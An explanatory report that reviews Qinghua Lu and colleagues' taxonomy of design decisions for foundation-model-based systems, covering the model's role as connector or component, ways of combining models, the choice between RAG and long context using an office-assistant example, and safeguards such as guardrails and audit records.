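# Qinghua Lu's taxonomy of design decisions for systems built on foundation models

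## What the taxonomy classifies and how it was made

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer pretrains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The most common kind is the large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text. Anyone building such a model into larger software has many choices to make first, such as whether to rent or train the model, how much of the work to give it, and who or what will check its answers. *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) classifies these choices, lists the alternatives for each, and compares the alternatives by cost, accuracy and a group of ethical qualities.

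All six authors worked at Data61, the digital technologies and data sciences arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Qinghua Lu, the first author, led Data61's Responsible AI science team in 2023 (SIGGRAPH Asia, *Qinghua Lu*) and now heads the Software Systems Research Group (CSIRO staff page, *Qinghua Lu*). CSIRO (2026) announced in May that it was combining Data61 with Manufacturing to form CSIRO Technology.

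### The vocabulary, with an office assistant

Suppose a company of a few hundred people wants to build an LLM-based program that answers staff questions about leave and expenses, drafts emails and books rooms. An employee asks it how much parental leave they have left, and asks it to let their manager know they'd like to start the leave in June.

The software architecture of this assistant consists of its parts, the relations between them and the properties of both. Components are the parts that compute or store something, such as the staff database and the calendar. Connectors let components interact, like the code that carries a query from the calendar to the database and returns the answer. Lu and colleagues argue that the LLM is a component that can also do a connector's work in four different ways, since it can turn the employee's loose sentence into a query the database can answer.

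An LLM reads text in units called tokens, often a word or a piece of one, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. The company's handbook and ten years of policy memos may not fit, or may cost too much to send with every question. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program searches these documents and adds the passages on parental leave to the prompt, the text that the model receives. A guardrail checks, changes or blocks what goes into or comes out of the model; here it might remove a colleague's salary from a reply. A verifier, which can be a person in HR or another program, checks an answer before anyone uses it. The assistant becomes an agent once the company lets the model break the request into steps and carry them out with tools (look up the balance, write the email, send it).

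If the leave balance is wrong, the company will want to know which model produced it and where that model came from. An AI bill of materials records the origins of a system's AI parts. A firm that builds such assistants for many clients might derive each one from a reference architecture, a template for concrete designs.

A design decision is any point at which the company could have built the assistant differently, and the alternatives at that point are design options. The company judges these options by quality attributes, such as cost, accuracy, privacy or ease of change. An option that does well on one attribute often does badly on another, so most of the work of choosing is weighing these trade-offs.

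### Three questions, three categories

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months researchers had published plenty of work on adapting models and wording prompts. Developers had tools such as LangChain for assembling a model's instructions. Lu and colleagues thought systematic work was missing on the design decisions around the model and how those decisions affect quality. Software architects had used taxonomies for similar purposes before, including one of connectors from 2000 and a comparison of scalable databases from 2015. With a compact list, an architect may notice options they would have overlooked out of habit, and can compare them on the same terms.

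The authors asked three research questions, and each became a category of the taxonomy.

"Pretraining and adaptation" covers the mechanisms for making a foundation model and fitting it to a task, and the consequences of using each. For the office assistant, this includes whether the company needs a foundation model at all, since a conventional model trained from scratch on labelled examples might sort incoming questions into leave, expenses and rooms well enough. It also includes whose foundation model to use, what data went into it, and how to adapt it to the company's work.

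The "architecture design" category covers the model's role among the system's other components, the ways of combining several models, and how the system gets from a request to a finished task. There are three options for the last of these. The user can prompt the model step by step in plain dialogue, the developers can steer it with prompt patterns (tested ways of wording a prompt), or an autonomous agent can take over the task.

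"Responsible-AI-by-design" means building safeguards into a system as part of its design. Lu and colleagues single out accountability as a key difficulty, because several parties contribute to every answer. When the assistant gives an employee the wrong leave balance, the fault may lie with the company's database, the firm that provides the model, or whoever supplied the search tool. Nobody can tell which unless the system kept a record of what happened. They also worry about misuse, and about whether people can trust the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

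The boundaries between the categories are loose. Lu and colleagues put the choice between renting a model and building one in-house under pretraining, although they call it "one of the most critical decisions when designing the architecture" and a company that rents a model does no pretraining. They also put the choice between a conventional model and a foundation model under pretraining, while calling it a major architecture decision. This matters little to a designer who uses the taxonomy as a checklist and goes through all of it, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted to classify existing systems or count how many decisions of each kind a project faces.

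Lu and colleagues compare design options on cost, accuracy and responsible-AI (RAI) properties. The last category covers about ten qualities, for which they cite Australia's national AI ethics principles: privacy, fairness, safety, security, explainability, transparency, contestability (whether people can challenge a decision), accountability, human-centred values, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment. These qualities can conflict. In an earlier draft, Lu and colleagues observe that a system that discloses its intermediate steps may gain people's trust but lose some data privacy. When they write that an option brings "more RAI-related issues", the reader has to work out which qualities they mean.

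The paper mentions other qualities in passing. It notes that foundation models make the pipeline more complex, and that fine-tuned and distilled models are hard to move from one base model to another. It also gives reliability as an example of a responsible-AI quality, though reliability is not on its list. The comparison does not consistently cover speed or ease of change, which most architects would want to know about.

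### One seed paper and 72 studies

Lu and colleagues used a systematic literature review to fill the categories. In this method, reviewers follow stated questions and rules for including studies so that others can repeat the review. They started from one seed paper, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, written by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in 2021, which introduced the term "foundation model". They then retrieved 810 of the works that cite it.

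To be included, a study had to discuss either systems based on foundation models or responsible AI for such models. Lu's team excluded papers in languages other than English, conference papers with a longer journal version, surveys, reviews, dissertations, tutorials, editorials and books. That left 80 studies, of which eight were removed after a quality assessment. One researcher extracted answers to the research questions from the remaining 72. Three researchers then turned those answers into a taxonomy through consultation and analysis.

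This kind of search finds only work that cites Bommasani and colleagues. Many engineers who wrote about LLMs in 2022 and 2023 had no particular reason to cite them, and much of what developers knew was in code repositories and product documentation, which citation searches don't cover. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their section on threats to validity that the search was incomplete. To fill some of the gaps, they drew on their own project experience, adapted some safeguards from their own pattern catalogue, and linked in footnotes to products such as Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent.

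All of that is sensible, but readers can't tell which entries came from the review, because no appendix links the 72 studies to the options. The reference list has 25 items, including the seed paper and two taxonomies, from 2000 and 2015, that are too old to have cited it. So the list leaves out at least 50 of the 72 studies. Sometimes one source supports several entries. The paper cites HuggingGPT, a system in which ChatGPT plans a task and passes the pieces to other models, for all four of the model's services as a connector.

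Repeating the review would also be difficult, because the prose of the method section omits the databases searched, the date of the search and the criteria for the quality assessment. Only one person extracted the data, so a misread study would have gone unnoticed unless another author happened to catch it.

### From framework to taxonomy

Lu and four of the co-authors first posted the work in May 2023, under the title *A Framework for Designing Foundation Model based Systems*. By January 2024 the preprint had reached its sixth version and acquired its present title. It had also acquired an author, Yue Liu, whose doctorate Lu and Zhu helped to supervise, as Liu records on a personal page. The authors had written out the review protocol and added the section on threats to validity. They had raised the options for combining several models from two to four, and had dropped some of the safeguards.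 (In one earlier draft there were fifteen, seven at the level of the model and eight at the level of the system around it.)

The May 2023 version already gives the number of studies as 72, eight months before the protocol that explains this number appeared. Most likely Lu and colleagues did the review before that first version and described it properly afterwards. If so, the newest study dates from spring 2023 at the latest, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, and the two extra options for combining models did not come from studies added later. Lu's team must then have found these options by rereading the same studies, in their own projects, or in reading outside the review.

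Lu and colleagues presented the paper in a ten-minute talk at CAIN, a conference on AI engineering, in Lisbon on 14 April 2024. The version in the proceedings is six pages long. The January 2024 preprint is longer, and in the rest of this report "the taxonomy" refers to the preprint.

### Options and trade-offs

The taxonomy contains two kinds of claim, and the 72 studies support one much better than the other. The better-supported kind is that a design option exists, which a single working example is enough to show. If somebody has used an LLM to plan a task and delegate it to other models, that option belongs on the list. A review of published systems is a decent way to find such options, so the entries are probably real, though the list may have gaps.

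The claims about trade-offs are harder to establish, because showing that one option costs more or gives more accurate answers than another requires comparing the two. Most of these claims are reasoned judgements by people with relevant experience, and they are appropriately hedged with "can" and "may". Lu and colleagues ran no experiments to compare options, such as building the office assistant in two ways and measuring the difference. Nor did they survey practising architects on whether the stated advantages and drawbacks match what happens in projects. A few comparisons do rely on other people's measurements, such as the claim that LoRA, a fine-tuning technique, cuts the number of parameters to train by a factor of 10,000 and GPU use by a factor of three.

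Such judgements can depend on circumstances that Lu and colleagues don't state, even when they are right. For example, a property company that wants a model with a good knowledge of real estate can pretrain an existing general model further on real-estate text, or pretrain a new model on general and real-estate text together. Lu and colleagues judge that the combined route may take less time and fewer resources because it has only one step. They cite an example of each route but no measurement comparing the two. Their argument has some force for an organisation that would have to pay for both steps itself. But they also allow for one organisation to make the general model and another to train it further. In that case, the property company would pay only for the second step, which would almost certainly cost it less than the combined route.

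## The model as connector, component or whole system

A company building an office assistant on a foundation model must decide which jobs to give the model and which to leave to the database, the calendar and ordinary code. Lu and colleagues approach this decision through a theory of connectors that software architects developed more than twenty years before ChatGPT.

### Four connector services

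In *Towards a taxonomy of software connectors* (2000), Mehta, Medvidovic and Phadke observed that research on assembling software from ready-made parts had mostly studied the parts and their interfaces. They instead classified the interactions between the parts. Mehta explains in *Software Connectors*, a short summary of the work, that connectors transfer data and control among components. Transferring control means handing over execution so that another component runs next.

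Connectors provide four kinds of service. Communication carries data, as when the calendar sends a list of free rooms to a booking page. Coordination passes control, as when the booking page starts the program that sends invitations. Conversion lets mismatched components work together, for example by changing one program's dates into the format another uses. Facilitation streamlines the interaction of components that could already work together. For example, a load balancer spreads requests over several servers. One connector can provide several services at once.

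The 2000 taxonomy has eight types of connector below these service categories, and many finer distinctions, such as whether a message arrives exactly once or may get lost. Lu and colleagues use only the service categories. Mehta warns that these leave much detail unexplained and can't by themselves help anyone build a new connector or analyse one. The categories give an architect words for the model's role, but not much guidance on designing it.

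Lu and colleagues describe uses for a foundation model as each of four types of connector. As a communication connector, an LLM extracts the meaning of a user's request and passes it to another component. As a coordination connector, it splits a complex task into subtasks, puts them in order and matches them to other models. As a conversion connector, it turns unstructured text into a machine-readable template. As a facilitation connector, it keeps chat logs, decides whether to run slow and often-used models locally, manages the dependencies between tasks and outputs, and summarises the results.

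The taxonomy cites HuggingGPT under every heading. It cites only two other systems in support, once each: PaLM-E, a model that combines language with images and robot sensor data, and MetaGPT, in which several LLM agents divide up the work of a software project. The idea therefore depends heavily on how HuggingGPT works internally.

### One request through HuggingGPT

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to the specialised models that developers share on Hugging Face, an online repository. LLMs at the time were largely limited to text, and on some tasks they did worse than specialised models.

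A user might upload a photograph and ask for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose. HuggingGPT puts the request into a planning prompt with a list of permitted task types, the chat history and several worked examples, one of which is much like this request. The prompt specifies that the output should be a list of tasks in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Each task has four fields: its name, its ID number, the IDs of any tasks it depends on, and its inputs.

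ChatGPT parses the request and returns a plan with two tasks. Task 0 detects the pose in the photograph and does not depend on another task. Task 1 generates a picture from the text "a girl reading a book" and a pose, given as a placeholder for task 0's output.

HuggingGPT then selects a model for each task. The descriptions of all the relevant models wouldn't fit in the context window, so the program keeps only models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and puts the descriptions of the top few into a prompt. ChatGPT returns the ID of one model and a reason for the choice. Shen and colleagues justify the ranking by saying that downloads reflect popularity and quality to some extent.

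Next, the program runs the pose model, replaces the placeholder with its output and runs the image generator. If the two tasks had been independent, the program would have run them at the same time. Finally, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and writes a reply that answers the user and describes the process. ChatGPT runs four times for this request, once to plan, twice to select a model and once to reply.

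The planning call alone provides three of the services, since it identifies what the user wants (communication), converts it into JSON (conversion) and sets the order of work (coordination). So a designer can't treat these services as alternatives, as they could with renting a model and training one.

Facilitation fits less well. In Shen and colleagues' account, ChatGPT only writes placeholders in the right fields when it plans. The surrounding program replaces them with real outputs and adds the chat logs to the prompt. Of the jobs that Lu and colleagues list under facilitation, only the summary clearly belongs to ChatGPT, and a summary written for the user does little to help two components interact. It seems more accurate to call HuggingGPT as a whole the connector. Mehta allows for composite connectors built from simpler connectors and possibly components, and a program containing an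 LLM fits that description.

### When a connector also answers

Lu and colleagues describe the model's connector services in detail but give no comparable account of its work as a component. This matters because classical theory separates the two roles. In their textbook slides *Software Connectors*, Taylor, Medvidovic and Dashofy say that components provide application-specific functions, while connectors handle interaction that doesn't depend on the application. For example, the same pipe can carry payroll data or weather data.

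Computation alone doesn't disqualify the LLM as a connector. Mehta counts a load balancer as one, though it has to compute which server is least busy. But a load balancer computes only where to send a request, while an LLM often computes part of the answer itself.

Another worked example in HuggingGPT shows this. A user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing. The plan sends the picture to four models, one each for captioning, image classification, object detection and question answering. ChatGPT then combines the four outputs into one reply. If the classifier's label were "wolf" and the caption mentioned a dog, the user would get whichever animal ChatGPT chose, whereas a pipe never has to make such a choice.

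The LLM in the office assistant can act as a connector for one question and a component for the next. When an employee asks how much parental leave they have left, the LLM can turn the question into a database query and put the resulting number into a sentence. When they ask whether they can start the leave before their probation ends, the LLM has to read the policy and reach a conclusion. The company can test the conversion by comparing the query with the question, but it needs somebody who knows the leave policy to test the conclusion.

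Even as a connector, an LLM provides weaker guarantees than a pipe or a procedure call. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers first tried to get reliably formatted output by specifying the format in the prompt and writing parsers for the result. In LangChain, this code grew from about 80 lines to more than a thousand as its developers added ways to retry and repair bad outputs. Fine-tuning on examples of the format helped but risked damaging the model's general abilities.

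Constrained decoding works better. An LLM writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The decoding software minimizes the probability of any token that would break the format, so the output follows the format. Zhang and colleagues report that the core of one widely used implementation is only about 200 lines long.

This solves most of the formatting problems in conversion. A correctly formatted query can still be for the wrong employee's leave balance, and the program that receives it cannot detect the error.

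### The component view

In *Large Language Models as Software Components*, Weber (2024) looks at the code around the model. Weber defines an LLM component as software that builds a prompt for a particular job, calls the model and handles the output. An application can contain several of these components, even if they all call the same model. Weber found 21 components in a sample of eleven mostly industrial or technical applications, and describes each component along thirteen dimensions.

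One dimension separates output that the application treats as data from output that controls what the application does next. MyCrunchGPT, an assistant for designing airfoils, runs engineering tools in an order its developers fixed in advance. Its LLM mainly extracts the tools' settings from what the user types, although from the outside the LLM seems to be running the tools. AutoDroid, a voice-control system for Android phones, calls its LLM again after each change on the screen to get the next action.

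The LLMs in MyCrunchGPT and AutoDroid both act as connectors, translating between a user and software. A bad output in MyCrunchGPT gives a tool the wrong number, but AutoDroid can press the wrong button, so its developers made it require the user's confirmation before it permanently deletes data or calls a contact.

Other dimensions record who or what uses the output and whether anything checks it first. Most of the sampled applications had no such check, and none used a second LLM to review the first one's output. Weber points out that research prototypes often leave out checks that a real product needs, so the sample may make checks look rarer than they were in practice.

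In Weber's terms, HuggingGPT has three LLM components, for planning, selecting and replying. A designer who treats them as separate components can test each one, and could move the simple job of selection to a cheaper model. The connector view gives no reason to split ChatGPT up this way, but it is better at prompting the designer to ask what the model connects and what has to pass through it.

Weber's scheme has its own difficulty with versatile models. In a control system for a flexible factory, one LLM component returns both a production plan for the machines and an explanation in ordinary language. Weber calls such components "overloaded" and classifies them by their main purpose, which loses some detail. The evidence is also thin in places. Microsoft hadn't disclosed how Excel's Copilot works, so Weber had to infer its design from a screencast and a report on copilot developers.

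*A Functional Software Reference Architecture for LLM-Integrated Systems* (Bucaioni, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) uses Lu's taxonomy as one of only three primary studies, but assigns most of the connecting to software outside the model. It divides a system into four layers: presentation, application logic, LLM integration and data. The pretrained LLM is in the integration layer, between software that prepares its input and software that formats its output. A separate Connector links the system to outside services such as Slack, and an Orchestrator in the logic layer determines the workflow.

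They matched this template to three open-source systems. In MaxKB, a question-answering system, the Orchestrator is a workflow engine that users set up by dragging and dropping. In Continue, a coding assistant, it is an extension to the code editor. This mapping shows where each function is implemented, which helps a team divide up the work or replace a part. It is less informative about HuggingGPT or AutoDroid, where much of the orchestration is in the LLM's output.

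For the office assistant I would start with Weber's components, because the most expensive mistakes will come from outputs that trigger an action.

### Four ways of combining models

A system can also contain more than one model. Lu and colleagues list four arrangements. Their first draft lacked two of these, the mixture with conventional models and the parallel arrangement.

A foundation model can work with conventional models, as in HuggingGPT. A company might keep an existing classifier that sorts expense claims and use the LLM only to talk to staff about them. Lu and colleagues give this option a single sentence, though it is the natural choice for an organisation that already has models it trusts.

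In a chain, several foundation models pass results to one another, usually as text. Lu's taxonomy includes Socratic Models as an example, a system that joins language, vision and audio models without further training. An assistant built this way could have a vision model describe a photographed receipt and a language model compare the description with the expenses policy. If the description gives the restaurant and the total but omits the wine, the language model can't apply a rule about alcohol. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If three models are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and nothing corrects them later, all three will be right only about 86% of the time.

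Models used in parallel perform the same task or contribute to a single decision. If three models were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 97% of the time. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain is likely to be smaller. Using three models also means paying for three answers each time.

In the monolithic arrangement, one large model handles text, images and other inputs together. Lu and colleagues give PaLM-E as the example and suggest that such a system might need no external software components.

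In a companion paper, *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compare the chain with the monolith. They write that a chain is easier to maintain, because developers can switch to a better vision model and leave the rest alone, but developers have to learn the abilities and limits of several models. One very large model may perform better, since its developer trained it on many kinds of data together. But it is harder to maintain, and few vendors may offer a comparable one, which makes it hard to switch vendors. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing between the two designs case by case, through experiments.

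Dependence on a vendor seems to come less from the number of models in a system than from whether the rest of the system relies on features specific to one vendor. Ten of Weber's eleven applications have a named model, and OpenAI made it in every case, including the applications with several LLM components. But MaxKB and Continue let their users choose among models from several companies.

### A forecast, and how to build for it

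In the same companion paper, Lu and colleagues predict that foundation models will gradually absorb the components around them. Their July 2024 text describes the architecture of the time as consisting of many narrow AI models and many non-AI components. They expect that in five years one foundation model will connect fewer narrow models with many non-AI components, and that in ten years there will be either a chain of foundation models or a single very large one, with fewer non-AI components in both cases.

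Lu et al. describe the single model inconsistently. They write that it requires no external components but then, more believably, list some that it may have, including a prompt optimiser and a continuous risk assessor.

As foundation models improve, they can absorb the functions of other components, which creates a problem that Lu and her colleagues call the moving boundary. A company may spend months on a component that a newer model makes unnecessary. Worse, the model may take over only part of a component and leave the rest in use.

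The remedy begins with giving each component a small responsibility. Suppose the assistant has one program that reads receipts, extracts the totals and checks them against the expenses policy. If the developers split it into three, they can drop the receipt reader when a new model handles images well, and keep the policy check. Lu and colleagues suggest dividing components by what models can do, which means developers have to guess where models will improve next.

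Lu and colleagues add two older design patterns. A microkernel is a small, stable core to which developers attach replaceable parts, so that a change stays within one part. An adapter translates between interfaces. For example, if an accounts program needs a total in a fixed field and a new model returns a sentence, an adapter extracts the total and puts it in the field. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that small parts have to exchange more messages and make the whole system harder to understand.

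Both patterns have a long record in conventional software, but there is little evidence that they solve this particular problem. Lu and colleagues evaluated the architecture by mapping it onto one of their own systems, a GPT-4 chatbot that helps scientists assess AI risks. This shows that the architecture can describe the chatbot. They would have learned more about the moving boundary by replacing GPT-4 with a more capable model and counting the components they had to change.

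The connector stage arrived earlier than Lu and colleagues predicted. They placed it five years away, but HuggingGPT, their own example of the architecture, dates from March 2023. By June 2024 Weber had described a commercial product, Honeycomb, whose LLM turned plain English into database queries. By 2026 products in which a model calls outside tools were common.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. Under MCP, a program called a server lists its tools, giving each a name, a plain-language description and an input specification. The application shows this list to the model, which returns a structured request for one of the tools. The application then has the server run the tool and passes the result back to the model. HuggingGPT divided the work similarly,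 with the model choosing what to run and ordinary code running it.

The forecast has held up well for narrow models, since general models now read images and documents that HuggingGPT had to send to a specialist. The forecast looks weaker for the databases, calendars and payment systems that models connect to through the protocol. A model can learn to read a receipt, but it has to get an employee's current leave balance from the company's records and the authority to approve a payment from the company. The ten-year forecast runs to 2034, so models could still take over more functions, though they will probably still need the company's current data and its authorization.

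MCP also makes adapters less work, because a company can write one server for its calendar and use it with any application that supports the protocol, whichever model the application uses. But if the application gives the model the descriptions of every tool at once, they take up space in the context window. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with the models on Hugging Face and shortlisted them by number of downloads, but a company with hundreds of tools needs a better way to shortlist them.

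## Choosing the model, its data and its safeguards

Designers of any system built on a foundation model have to choose where the model comes from, how to fit it to the task and where to run it. The table lists the arguments Lu and colleagues gave for and against each option in May 2023. A dash means they gave no argument on that side.

| Decision | Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Conventional | More control over how the model is made; easy to add guardrails | Costly data collection and labelling; low accuracy if data are scarce |
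| | Foundation | Pay per request, or share one model across the organisation | Harder to manage; training data may be biased or sensitive |
| Source | External | Cheap to start; often more accurate on more tasks | A black box; the provider may reuse customers' data |
| | In-house ("sovereign") | Complete control; departments can share it | Heavy investment in data, computing and people |
| Pretraining data | General | Cheaper than adding domain data | Less accurate on specialist tasks |
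| | General, then domain | More accurate and reliable on specialist tasks | Costs more; two steps |
| | Both together | Same gains, perhaps in less time | More complex infrastructure; may need extra safeguards |
| Adaptation | Examples in the prompt | No change to the model's parameters | Few examples fit |
| | Full fine-tuning | More accurate | Extremely expensive for large models |
| | Partial fine-tuning | Far fewer parameters to train | Tied to one base model |
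| | Distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) | Smaller and more efficient | Tied to one base model |
| Internal documents | In the prompt | No retraining | Limited by the context window |
| | RAG | Cheaper, more accurate, more responsible | – |
| Place | Server | No maintenance cost for users | – |
| | Edge (on or near the user's device) | Faster responses | Suits smaller, less capable models |
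| Connection | Online | Allows control over the model's use | Needs the internet |
| | Offline | Works without a connection | – |

The choices of where to get the model and how to give it an organisation's documents look quite different at the end of 2026.

Adaptation and data integration also overlap in the table. Examples in the prompt fall under adaptation and documents in the prompt fall under data integration, but both are in-context learning and take up the same context window. A company that fills the prompt with sample answers has less room for its policies, so it makes sense to decide on the examples and documents together.

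### Between renting and building

Training a foundation model from scratch is unrealistic for a company of a few hundred people. It suits governments better, and in 2023 Lu and colleagues gave the example of the UK's initial £100 million for its own models. In July 2024 they added a third source of models to their reference architecture, an external model that the organisation customises.

Anyone can take this middle way when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company can download them, run the model on its own servers and fine-tune it. Employees' questions about illness or parental leave then stay inside the company, and no vendor can retire the model at an inconvenient time.

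Downloadable models lag somewhat behind closed ones in ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each downloadable model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

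These figures grow daily until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag at release shows no clear trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Using a different index, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

A lag of three or four months probably matters little for an assistant that looks up leave rules, but it may matter a lot for a firm selling a coding agent against rivals that use the best closed model. Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that runs the model itself pays for hardware and staff instead.

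A company that downloads a model can control where it runs and how it changes from then on, but not how its developer trained it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data, so the company can't check what biases went in. There are exceptions outside that group, such as a Swiss public consortium, also described by Mozilla, that trained a national model and released the weights, data and training code.

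### An assistant that answers from 2,000 pages

An employer's assistant might have to answer questions from 2,000 pages of handbook and policy memos. The taxonomy equates GPT-4's context window of 128,000 tokens with about 300 pages, so these documents would be nearly seven times longer than the model could take in at the end of 2023. The employer would have needed RAG or some other way to cut the text down.

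Estimates of the number of tokens on a page vary widely, though. The May 2023 draft equated 8,000 tokens with 50 pages, or 160 tokens a page, which would lower the total to 320,000. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial, or 667 tokens a page, which would raise the total to 1.33 million. The employer should count the tokens in its own documents before choosing a design.

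At 853,000 tokens, all the documents now fit in the context window of either Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, though at the highest of the three rates they would fit in neither. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, but the price of input doubles for requests above 272,000. GPT-6.2 Astra also can't be fine-tuned, so an employer that wants fine-tuning needs a different model.

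Lu and colleagues wrote that RAG can be more accurate than putting documents in the prompt. Comparisons from 2026 mostly suggest the opposite when the whole text fits in the prompt. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 162 questions about using three factory machines safely. With all three manuals in the prompt, 73.1% of the answers were correct, against 65.4% for RAG that searched by meaning. Of the 324 paired answers, 52 were correct only with the full manuals and 27 only with RAG.

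How well long context compares with RAG depends largely on how good the RAG is. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test built from full-length novels, long context beat simple RAG by 10.9% on average where the text fitted the context window. It beat agentic RAG, in which the model directs its own searches, by 4.4%. Accuracy fell as the texts got longer for all three methods.

Length is a concern here because the employer's documents are more than three times as long as Hamilton's manuals. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one lookup task dropped by 14 percentage points when the relevant fact was in the middle of a 500,000-token input. Newer models may do better. Their long-context system still beat simple RAG on both benchmarks, by 58.4% to 41.2% and by 52.1% to 36.8%.

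The claim that RAG is cheaper has held up, but the size of the saving depends on caching. Hamilton and colleagues' long-context prompts, which included the full manuals, averaged about 248,000 input tokens, compared with about 8,400 for their RAG prompts, and cost 26 times as much per question. Their figures are consistent with paying the full list price for every token. Providers now offer large discounts when successive prompts begin with the same text, because they can reuse the earlier processing. ModelIndex's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens at full price and $0.20 per million for cached ones.

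Applied to the employer's assistant, and assuming RAG prompts as long as Hamilton's, these prices give the following input costs:

| What goes into the prompt | Input tokens | Cost per question | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 pages, full price | 853,000 | $6.82 | about $34,100 |
| All 2,000 pages, cached | 853,000 | $0.17 | about $850 |
| Passages found by RAG, full price | 8,400 | $0.07 | about $340 |

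The totals leave out the cost of generating the answers, filling the cache and running the search. With caching, using the full documents costs about two and a half times as much as RAG, instead of a hundred times as much. An employer might well pay that for better answers.

The evidence on waiting time conflicts. Hamilton and colleagues found no significant difference between methods, which all averaged about five seconds. Olufadewa and colleagues measured 48.5 seconds for long context and 1.2 seconds for simple RAG, but their inputs were often much longer. The employer's case is closer to the Olufadewa study, although caching should reduce both the wait and the bill.

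RAG can also help protect privacy, which may be part of why Lu and colleagues called it more responsible. The employer can restrict each search to documents the person asking is allowed to read. If every prompt contains every memo, the employer can rely only on the model not to reveal a managers-only memo to a trainee.

A system can use both methods. Olufadewa and colleagues' system first answers with RAG and measures the model's uncertainty as the average entropy over the first 30 tokens. Entropy is zero when the model gives all the probability to one next token and rises as the probability spreads. An even split among four tokens gives about 1.4, using natural logarithms. If the average is above 1.2, the system discards the answer and starts again with the full text. A small classifier sends questions about a whole document straight to the full text.

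This hybrid used the full text for 18.2% of questions and cut token spending by 70.7%. It kept 97.4% of long context's accuracy on one benchmark and slightly more on the other. But it needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some vendors don't provide.

For this employer, RAG looks like the better default, mainly because of the access restrictions. The full text is worth adding for questions that a few passages can't answer, such as which policies conflict with a new leave law, but the restricted memos would have to be removed from it first.

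### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Neither method prevents the assistant from giving a wrong or harmful answer. Lu and colleagues divide safeguards into model-level and system-level ones.

At the model level, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model's parameters using people's ratings of its responses, so that it produces more of what they rate highly. In adversarial testing, experts try to provoke wrong or irresponsible answers so that the developer can correct the model's weaknesses. More than 50 experts did this for OpenAI's GPT-4. Data governance means checking the sources of training data for reliability and bias.

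An employer that rents its model has to rely on the vendor for nearly all of this. But it can and should run adversarial tests on the finished assistant, because the staff database and the calendar create weaknesses that the vendor could not test for. For example, somebody who asks for help with a colleague's reference could also get the colleague's salary history.

The first system-level safeguard is control over access. A provider that offers a model only through an API, an interface for calling it over the internet, can limit its use and cut off people who misuse it. The provider loses that control once people can download the model's weights. Using downloaded weights, the middle way between renting and building, therefore gives the employer more privacy but removes a safeguard that Lu and colleagues recommend for preventing harmful uses.

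Risk assessment continues while the system runs, through a component that monitors measures of risk and can change or reject a request that looks dangerous. Guardrails do more specific jobs, and the reference architecture places them at three points. Before the model runs, guardrails can remove personal details from the question. During the task, they can check the retrieved passages and the tools the model calls, and afterwards they can check the answer.

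Prompt refusal is hard to classify as a model-level or system-level guardrail. Lu and colleagues describe it as training the model to recognise and refuse harmful tasks, which only someone who trains the model can do. Their first draft therefore put it at the model level, but the later taxonomy lists it among the system-level guardrails, and in the reference architecture it is a filter. This matters because trained refusal comes with the model, whereas the employer has to build and test a filter itself.

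For explanation, the taxonomy offers "think aloud", which shows users the system's intermediate steps, and "think silently", which hides them to protect business data. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so these steps may be becoming a weaker basis for users' trust.

Audit records help people find out afterwards what went wrong. A "black box", named after the flight recorder, records the models' inputs, outputs and versions. A co-versioning registry tracks which versions of the system's AI parts belong together. Audit records also include the AI bill of materials and standardised reports that give regulators and users the main facts.

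Several of these are older than ChatGPT. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) collected reusable solutions, or patterns, from 205 academic publications and 69 items from companies, governments and other practitioners, found in a search that ended in July 2022. It sorted the patterns into governance, development process and product. By January 2023 the catalogue had 63 patterns, 22 of them for products, according to *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023).

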